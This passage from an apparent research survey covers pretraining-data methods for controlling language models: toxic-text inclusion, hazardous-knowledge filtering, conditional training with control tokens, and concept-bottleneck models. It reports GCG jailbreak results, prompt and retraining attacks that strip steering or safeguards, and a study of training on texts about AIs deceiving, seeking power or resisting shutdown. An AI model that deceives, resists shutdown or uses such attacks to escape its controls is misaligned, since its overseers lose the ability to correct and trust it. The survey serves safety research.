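Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both datasets, with almost no increase in loss. Its Toxigen score of 16.25 was also lower than the 18.99 of a model trained on text with toxicity labels inserted.

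With heavier steering, the advantage held on only one dataset. The two models' losses were closest when the 4chan model was under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model scored 8.19 on Toxigen and the clean model 19.82. On Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 14.28 and 13.33 respectively, so the toxic text brought no gain there.

The losses also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. If toxicity had a less entangled direction in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged that model less than the clean one. Instead, medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. The same setting may have shifted the 4chan model's activations more. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that toxic text can make toxicity easier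 to suppress than that reduced entanglement is the reason.

### Too much toxic text

At every steering strength, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity increased again but stayed below the clean model's level.

The toxicity scores in the table have a similar turning point after two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

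| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Including toxic text in the pretraining data produced a large gain for DPO, and loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73 when that text made up 10% of the data. For fine-tuning, the gain on Toxigen was less than 2 points at best.

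The entanglement hypothesis doesn't predict that adding more 4chan text will eventually do more harm than good. One possible reason this happens is that the extra text also strengthens the model's habit of writing like 4chan, which at some point outweighs the benefit of the better representation. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment, and the 10% figure probably won't carry over to other models. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a 10% share would mean adding hundreds of billions of tokens of abusive text.

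### The jailbreak result

Li and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the models with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model answer harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan text.

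A gap of 15 successes in 200 could easily be luck. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The difference of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to 17 percentage points. If both models were tested on the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt might give a clearer result. Even then, the comparison would favour the 4chan model, because strong steering had raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model.

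### Larger models and text about deceptive AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a related experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The undesirable text was about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. The researchers trained one model on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, a second on similar text with most discussion of AI removed, and a third on the ordinary text plus artificial documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the total.

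The team gave all three models the same post-training. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in each of 2,671 scenarios, before and after post-training.

| Training text | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| With added misbehaviour | 50.8% | 26.9% |

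The model trained on the most text about misbehaviour ranked worst before post-training and best after it. The order after post-training was the same on 1,503 further questions for which the team had written no documents. The reversal resembles what Li and colleagues found for toxicity, and Tice and colleagues mention Li's explanation as a possibility.

There are good reasons for caution, though. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too much compute for the team to repeat the runs with other seeds. The third model's rate of bad choices also began to fall during mid-training, before post-training and while its training data still included text about misbehaviour. The team could not explain this.

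The result may also depend on when the text appears. A model given documents about misbehaviour only in mid-training made bad choices 44.6% of the time after post-training, more often than the model trained on ordinary text. The mid-training model had read about a tenth as many of the documents, so the comparison does not separate the effects of timing and quantity. It does show that undesirable text added late can do harm that lasts through post-training.

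Another model did better than any of these, making bad choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. Its added documents described AIs behaving well, often after considering a bad action and rejecting it. Training data can therefore include descriptions of bad behaviour if they present it as something to avoid. However, the model's average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%.

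Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others, from some point onward, were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The earlier the other material was introduced, the better a probe could separate safe from harmful text. But the refusals alone could account for the safer behaviour, so the experiment can't show how much learning about harm contributed.

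### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for filtering when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The researchers tried to keep models from learning about biological threats, using a safer proxy for the most dangerous material. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques.

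Their full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the topic. The team kept 6,178 terms that were specific enough to it.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two. About 92% of documents passed at this step.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold.

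The stricter "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a test set, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That second figure could be quite different on ordinary web text, because most of the test set consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the search had already flagged.

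The strong filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology. When the team added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Building both stages and running them on all the text added only 0.83% to the training compute.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Picking the longest option scored 46% on the full benchmark, so the team tested the models on questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. On these harder questions, accuracy fell from 43.0% without filtering to 35.4% with the strong filter, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The average on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

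The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed topic when the team retrained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training safeguards withstood. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of those safeguards, called circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

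This does not make the models safe against a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run many more. They expect the attacker to have more trouble obtaining good training documents, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the abstract along with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about a passage on a topic they had barely studied. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same ability to help users it trusts, by giving only them access to a database of sensitive biology.

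Circuit breaking, which trains the model so that harmful passages no longer produce their usual activations, can close this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues found that undesirable text made a model easier to control, while O'Brien and colleagues got a safer model by removing such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the texts taught different things. A model can compose an insult from ordinary words even if it has read few insults. But modifying a virus requires precise facts found in few documents, and a model that never reads those documents has no other source for them.

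They tested this on two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one of which had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. Filtering made that model only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and much easier to jailbreak with a prompt containing examples of compliance. The result supports their distinction, but both models were small, and the need for facts was not the only difference between the harmful requests and the biology questions.

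Filtering can also reduce a bad tendency. Tice and colleagues lowered the rate of bad choices in their pretrained models from 44.7% to 30.9% by removing discussion of AI from the training data. Most of that advantage over models trained on ordinary text disappeared after post-training.

A developer may also want a model that lacks hazardous knowledge but can still recognise a hazardous request, for instance so that a probe can flag questions about nerve agents. Filtering could weaken that probe by making the topic rare in the training data. The circuit-breaking results are mildly reassuring, because that method needs harmful passages to produce activations that training can single out, and it worked on filtered models. Comparing probes on filtered and unfiltered models would be a more direct test.

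For many topics, developers will have to choose document by document. A model probably needs to read about deception to represent it well, and it could do so in stories or news reports. But Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning may be worth filtering, because they could help a model work out when someone is watching. Virology is harder to divide this way, since the same paper may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. A developer might prefer to keep such papers and confine what the model learns from them to parameters that can be removed later.

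## Labelling training text so that behaviour can be selected later

Developers may keep hateful text in the training data so that the model can represent it well, but the model then also learns to write it. Conditional training addresses this by labelling each passage, for instance as "good" or "bad", and training the model on both kinds. Whoever runs the model then asks for the "good" kind. People choose what the labels mean before training, so they can control the model's output without searching the finished model for a steering direction.

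### How conditional training works

The basic method has four steps:

1. A classifier or a fixed rule scores each passage for some property, such as toxicity.
2. A program compares the score with a threshold and inserts a control token before the passage. A control token is an extra item in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text never contains. A sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" can do the same job.
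3. The developer trains the model on all the labelled text, with the usual objective of predicting the next token.
4. At use, the operator inserts the "good" token at the point where the model starts writing.

Here is an invented passage with a label on each sentence. The words in capitals stand for control tokens.

> GOOD The council voted to close the library on Sundays. BAD Only a moron would defend those parasites. GOOD The change takes effect in May.

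An ordinary model learns p(next token | earlier text). A conditional model learns p(next token | earlier text, label). For a passage made of segments x₁ to xₙ with labels c₁ to cₙ, training maximises:

log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | everything earlier) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything earlier)]

The first term trains the model to predict the label, so an overseer can also use the probability it gives to "bad" as an estimate of how likely toxic text is to follow. The second term trains it to write text that fits the label. Some methods leave out the first term.

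Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a simplified model to explain why a label helps. Without one, a model has to infer from the text what kind of document it is continuing:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, label) × p(label | text), summed over the labels

Suppose an insult comes next 30% of the time in bad text and 0.1% of the time in good text. After a neutral prompt, the model assigns a 10% probability to the text being bad, so the probability of an insult is about 3%. After an abusive prompt, the probability that the text is bad rises to 90%, and the probability of an insult rises to about 27%. Fixing the label at "good" would keep the probability of an insult at 0.1% after either prompt. The label is less effective in real models because their output still depends on the abusive prompt and may continue in its style.

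### Early experiments

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other objectives. Filtering dropped low-scoring documents. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments. The other two, borrowed from reinforcement learning, gave more weight to text with higher scores. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The goal for each model was either to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, or to follow a style guide for Python code.

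Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was the only alternative to ordinary training that gave one of the best trade-offs between behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering produced slightly better Python style but reduced general ability the most on the code and personal-information tasks. Conditional training did worse than ordinary training on a test of whether programs worked. The team scored the models' text with the same classifiers that had labelled the training data, so the results don't capture toxicity that the classifiers missed.

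The team then tested whether labelling could start later in training. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and used labels only for the rest. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. When another language model wrote prompts to draw out personal information, it needed ten rounds to raise the fully labelled model's score to the level a late-labelled model reached after one. But the attacks kept getting more effective, with no sign of levelling off.

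Google added control tokens marking toxicity to part of the training data for its large language model PaLM 2. *Dolma* (2024) notes that the company published too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) wrote the labels in ordinary text. Their MEDA format puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before a sample, and their INST format uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most of the clearly toxic samples and many of the clearly harmless ones. With INST, about 65% of samples had no label, which helped the models learn to handle unlabelled text.

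Li and colleagues tested both formats on Olmo-1B as part of their study of 4chan text, using the same measures of toxicity and loss.

| Training text | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no labels | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| MEDA labels | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST labels | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |

Requesting non-toxic text roughly halved toxicity on one dataset and hardly changed it on the other. Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported a much larger effect on Real Toxicity Prompts, where INST made at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts 61% less likely. The two teams used different measures and training data, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the benefit depends on the setup.

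Labels also raised the loss by 0.11–0.13, compared with 0.05 for 4chan text and weak steering. Li and colleagues object that artificial strings distort the training distribution. A model that has often seen a label before a passage may predict less well when the label is missing.

### Warning tags during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled only the harmful text when training models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored a corpus of 600 billion tokens for safety and inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, with the tags amounting to 5% of each passage's length. Because the tag appears in the middle of text, the model learns to predict it wherever harmful content is likely.

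The team used these predictions in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. The model develops several candidate continuations at once, and at each step the program checks the probability the model gives to the tag coming next in each one. If four candidates give the tag probabilities of 20%, 12%, 3% and 1%, the program discards the first two and then chooses between the others by how likely their text is. This requires extra computation for every token.

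The main test measured how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. A model pretrained on the raw text complied 38.8% of the time. Adding examples of refusals, moral lessons, and harmful passages rewritten with context reduced this to 20.0%, and adding the tag and search reduced it to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as with ordinary training.

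When the team instead pretrained a model normally and introduced the tag during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. This supports early labelling. However, the model pretrained with the tag also appears to have been trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the tag's timing may explain only part of the gap.

Sam and colleagues varied when in pretraining the whole set of measures began. With Safe Beam Search, models were safest when tagging began at the start. Starting early also improved probes more with the tag than without it, so a label added for control can also make a concept easier to observe. However, early tagging made the search refuse slightly more harmless requests. It also left models more vulnerable to optimised jailbreaks than starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining did.

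*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserted written reflections into selected documents instead of using tags, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens.

### Web addresses and quality labels

Some labels don't have to be added by hand because web data already includes them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. They removed the domains for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. This method, called MeCo, improved average benchmark scores in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

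Putting a domain in the prompt can also steer the model. Starting the prompt with a trivia site's domain raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%, and using Wikipedia's domain reduced toxic output. The last stage of training, without domains, proved important. A model that had domains throughout training scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. The team trained each model only once but expected little variation between runs.

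Training with metadata can also make a model worse at inferring context for itself. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata inferred the hidden type of a text less accurately from short prompts. With longer prompts, they caught up and did better on downstream tasks.

The evidence on which labels help is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) got large gains from quality labels in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model grade documents on a five-level scale and inserted the grade before the text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way on roughly 106 billion tokens averaged 48.7% across eight benchmarks, compared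 with 43.1% for ordinary training.

The way people used the models may explain the difference. When Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model, the version trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one until someone requested a quality level. In a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, the method raised the score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered the score on another by 4.7, compared with ordinary training on the same data.

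These gains are in ability rather than oversight, but they matter when weighing a design's drawbacks. Unlike scan circuitry, which slows a chip down, some labels make training more efficient. Labels may also help with observability. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that probes could identify a document's topic better in models trained with more detailed labels.

### A control channel that the prompt cannot overwrite

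In all these methods, the label is in the same input as the text, so a prompt can compete with it. Castillo and colleagues instead processed labels with a separate network, an encoder. The main model reads the encoder's output while writing, but the text cannot change that output. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, on 500 billion tokens by repeating 54 billion tokens of text about nine times.

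The labels came from a sparse autoencoder built for a different model, Gemma 3 4B. The team discarded unclear features and grouped the rest into 844 units, each with a description. For each short segment of training text, the team gave the model labels marking some units as active and some as inactive, and left out the others. The team also joined segments from different documents so that the earlier text would predict the next segment poorly and the model would have to rely on the labels. During normal use, the model predicts the labels for its next segment, and an operator can override them.

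The team steered several models towards 50 concepts and had another language model try to undo the steering by adding text to the prompts. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such instructions, kept 85%, so fine-tuning after pretraining gave much of the same robustness against this attack. The gap was wider against a stronger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which broke the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 in the fine-tuned Pythia.

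Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a Pythia model with similar post-training. The team attributes the lower score to the repeated data. A smaller experiment tests the design more fairly, because both models had about 400 million parameters and were trained on the same data with the same recipe. After attacks through the prompt, the model with the separate channel kept concept scores of 1.25–1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

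### The cost of labelling

Someone has to run a classifier over the whole corpus unless the labels come free. At 2 operations per parameter per token for running a model and 6 for training one, and if both models read the same text once:

labelling compute / training compute = parameters of labelling model / (3 × parameters of trained model)

Korbak and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter toxicity classifier for a language model of the same size, so by this estimate labelling took a third as much compute as training. The same classifier would add 0.6% to the training compute of a model with 7 billion parameters.

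Detailed labels need a larger labelling model. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to label text for a 3-billion-parameter one would add about 44% to the training compute, close to the 50% that Castillo and colleagues estimate for a corpus used only once in training. They reduced this to 5–10% by labelling a small corpus and training on it repeatedly, which may have lowered the model's benchmark scores.

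Another option is to label only some of the text. Cui and colleagues labelled 15% of a mixture, mainly mathematics and code, and got an average score of 53.1%, compared with 53.2% from labelling all of it. They found quality grades less reliable on general web text. Their method reached some scores with up to 2.8 times less compute than ordinary training, including the compute used for labelling.

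### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 passages are toxic, and a classifier catches 36 of them but wrongly flags 48 harmless ones. The "good" class then has 916 passages, of which 4 (0.4%) are toxic, about a tenth of the original rate. But only 36 of the 84 passages in the "bad" class are toxic, so the model learns to associate the "bad" label with harmless text too. A program that uses the label as a warning, as Safe Beam Search does, would then reject a lot of harmless text.

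Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer has enough pretraining compute. This is mildly encouraging for conditional training, because a missed toxic passage has a similar effect in both methods. Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. For example, if a classifier tends to flag harmless posts in a particular dialect, requesting "good" text will also steer the model away from that dialect.

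A label's description can mislead people too. Castillo and colleagues chose units whose descriptions matched a one-sentence request. The resulting settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to those they had derived from examples, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised this to 0.41 on new concepts.

### Whether the control survives post-training

The domain labels in MeCo still worked after 16 billion tokens of training without them, and the warning tag still worked after fine-tuning on mathematics. Both results suggest that later training does not easily erase a control learned in pretraining.

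In several of these projects, however, the developers kept using the labels in post-training. Maini and colleagues added tagged examples to the instruction data, Castillo and colleagues added 140 million tokens of steered conversations, and Cui and colleagues put quality labels in the system message. With labels in both pretraining and post-training, the gain from quality labels shrank to 0.8–1.7 points on average. All of this post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Developers of current assistants also use long runs of reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to ignore a label if that led to more reward.

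### Who can select the behaviour

A model that has learned what "bad" means can also produce bad text on request. Gao and colleagues showed a mild version of this when they put 4chan's domain before a set of easy science questions, which lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 66.7%. A user who could insert a "bad" control token might get toxic text just as easily. Someone running a model with warning tags could reverse Safe Beam Search to keep the candidates most likely to produce the tag.

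A company that runs the model on its own servers can remove control tokens from users' messages and insert the "good" token itself. Removing the label is harder when it is an ordinary sentence or a web address, since users can write those in many ways. A separate channel for labels offers better protection, though Castillo and colleagues warn that an attacker might still use the prompt to influence the labels the model predicts for itself.

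Labelling does not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who has them can set the label. Attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle-3B's activations also weakened its steering about as much as they weakened steering added after training. Labelling is therefore a poor substitute for filtering when the text contains dangerous knowledge, since the model learns that knowledge however the text is labelled.

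## Building named concepts into the model

A control token lets an operator choose what a model writes, but an overseer who wants to know what the model is representing still has to search its activations. Developers can also use labels during training to assign meanings to some activations, so that one stands for "banking" and another for "sarcasm".

The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. The network first scores its input for a set of concepts that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier could score a photo for "yellow breast" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. If it gets the beak wrong, a person can correct that score and the answer will update. Training adds a concept loss to the usual loss on the answer, so every example needs concept labels. A fixed list of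 concepts rarely covers everything a model needs to generate text or images, and a 2024 version for generative models added a second channel for concepts without labels.

Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each word several vectors meant to capture its different senses. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depend on the context. The vectors themselves stay the same in every context, so an edit to one applies everywhere the word appears. Nobody names the senses in advance. Madsen and colleagues note that all this earlier work was much smaller in scale than their model, Steerling-8B, and used far fewer concepts.

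### The concept library

Steerling-8B was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 150 billion. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The concept module also works in ordinary next-token models.

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a pretraining corpus, so it built one in three steps:

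1. A language model tagged a sample of 44 million passages with short phrases, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. The team added about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, for a total of 33,732.
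3. A smaller model used this list to label the whole corpus in passages of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.

The list follows the contents of the corpus, so 38% of the concepts are scientific. Only eight labels are in the alignment category. An overseer worried about deception or power-seeking would probably want many more, and would have to add them before training.

The labels are also noisy. An automated judge gave the labelling model's choices an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". The team counted a score of 2, or "weakly present", as a success.

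To test whether people could understand the concepts, the team showed nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. The annotators judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept and that 17% were incoherent. In a second, blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's own names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the training text, but it does not establish whether they match the model's internal variables.

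### Splitting an output score among concepts

At each position, the network's last layer produces a list of 4,096 activations, h. An ordinary model multiplies h by a vector W for each possible token to get that token's logit. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- The known channel, k̂, is for the 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their activations.
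- The unknown channel, û, works the same way for 101,196 concepts that the model forms without labels.
- The residual, ε, is whatever remains after subtracting the other two from h.

Multiplication by W distributes over the sum, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

Here is an invented example with two activations instead of 4,096. The text is "The bank raised its interest", h is (2.5, 1.0), and the vector W for the token "rates" is (1, 2).

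| Part | Activation | Vector | Share of h | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (known) | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| Rivers (known) | 0.1 | (1, −2) | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | | | (2.5, 1.0) | 4.5 |

If an operator sets the banking activation to 0 and leaves the other rows alone, the logit falls by exactly 3.6, to 0.9. This works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recalculated the residual by subtraction, the residual would grow to (1.9, 1.2) and the logit would return to 4.5.

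The split is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. This exactness guarantees that the contributions predict the effect of an edit at this layer, but not that the names are accurate or that the concepts account for much of the output. The split also covers only the final step of the computation, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced an activation of 0.9 for banking.

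The final version of the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, which keeps explanations to a manageable length. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts the model learned without labels, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode characters. People had to identify these after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

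### The training losses

The architecture provides a place for each concept, but training has to make the model use it as intended. Guide Labs added three losses to the usual one for predicting text, L_text:

L = L_text + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_independence

The λs set the weight of each added loss, and all three were 1.

The concept loss teaches the model to detect the labelled concepts. Each label applies to a whole passage, but the model produces an activation at every token. The program therefore treats the activations as probabilities and calculates the chance that concept c appears at least once:

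p_c = 1 − (1 − k_c,1)(1 − k_c,2)…(1 − k_c,T)

The product runs over the passage's hidden tokens, the ones the model has to predict. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares this with the label y, which is 1 if the passage has the concept and 0 otherwise, and averages over all n concepts:

L_concept = −(1/n) Σ [y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)]

In the example, the concept adds 0.45 to the sum if the label is 1 and 1.02 if it is 0. The formula treats a missing label as a sign that the concept is absent, even though the labelling model may have missed it.

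Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence that it detects concepts well, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test on new text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative figure, an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text. Even with that AUROC, the model could produce many false alarms for rare concepts.

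The reconstruction loss trains the unknown channel to represent whatever the labelled concepts leave out. Its target is h minus the known channel as it would be with the true labels, k̂_true:

L_reconstruction = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Suppose the true labels in the example are 1 for banking and 0 for rivers. Then k̂_true is (2, 1) and the target is (0.5, 0), which û matches exactly, so the loss is zero. The residual is still (0.1, 0.3) because the model predicted 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

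The independence loss discourages the unknown channel from duplicating the known one. The program subtracts each channel's average over a batch of B tokens, giving matrices K and U with one row per token and d columns, and then penalises any tendency for the two to rise and fall together:

L_independence = ‖UᵀK‖² / (d²(B − 1))

Suppose the known values in a single dimension are 0, 0, 1, 1 across four tokens. If the unknown values are also 0, 0, 1, 1, the loss is 0.33. If the unknown values are instead 0, 1, 0, 1, the loss is 0, because knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. The formula detects only linear relationships, so the channels could still share information in nonlinear ways. Both this loss and the reconstruction loss update only the part of the network that computes the unknown channel.

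### Leakage

A concept's activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. For example, a model could give banking an activation of 0.9 in formal articles and 0.8 in casual ones. Both values mean that banking is present, but the difference between them also encodes the style. Thousands of concepts could together carry a lot of unlabelled information this way. This problem is called leakage, and the text-prediction loss encourages it because any extra information that reaches the output layer can improve the predictions.

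The countermeasure is to replace the predicted activations with the true labels during training, written as 1s and 0s that contain no other information. The text-prediction loss then can't reshape the predicted activations, because the output no longer depends on them. Koh and colleagues did this at every training step. But a language model has no labels once people start using it, so it also needs practice with its own predictions. Steerling-8B's training used the true labels at every step at first, half the time by the middle of pretraining, and not at all by the end of mid-training.

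A trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model supports keeping some true labels throughout pretraining. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens each concept promotes match the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the model in training kept receiving true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the share of true labels fell to zero. General ability was the same in both cases.

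That rating is only indirect evidence about leakage, because a concept can promote the right words and still carry other information. A more direct test would be to train a probe to recover an unlabelled fact, such as the writer's gender, from the activations of unrelated concepts. The test should use the finished model, because by the end of mid-training the text-prediction loss was again acting on the model's own concept predictions at every step.

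A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argued that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable without the named concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The exact split partly answers this objection, because it measures how much each concept adds to a logit. But the published share of 0.876 includes unnamed concepts, so the named ones may still contribute little.

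### Why the team kept the residual

The first design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, which is the part of the model that nobody can interpret. It passed only the known and unknown channels to the output layer. Models with and without the module, compared at three sizes, had almost the same benchmark accuracy.

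Madsen and colleagues later got a much worse result in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the residual, loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. The concepts' share of the output rose to 100%, but only because removing the residual left no other channel.

A change to the unknown channel may partly explain why the two accounts differ. To save memory, the team now builds the channel's vectors from only 256 independent directions, while h in the trial model had 2,304 dimensions. Anything the named concepts missed would have had to fit into those 256 directions. Even with the residual in place, this change reduced the concepts' share of the output from about 0.90 to 0.80.

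The team randomly switched off part of the residual during training, 10% at first and 30% in mid-training, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Developers may therefore be able to train with the residual and remove it when a more complete explanation matters. That would still leave the unknown channel, which has three times as many concepts as the named list.

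### The module's share of the parameters

The shares below are all for the same list of concepts. They are based on the parameter counts, excluding token embeddings, that Madsen and colleagues give for each model size.

| Parameters in the rest of the network | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% |
| 24 million | 79% |
| 87 million | 55% |
| 198 million | 38% |
| 401 million | 26% |
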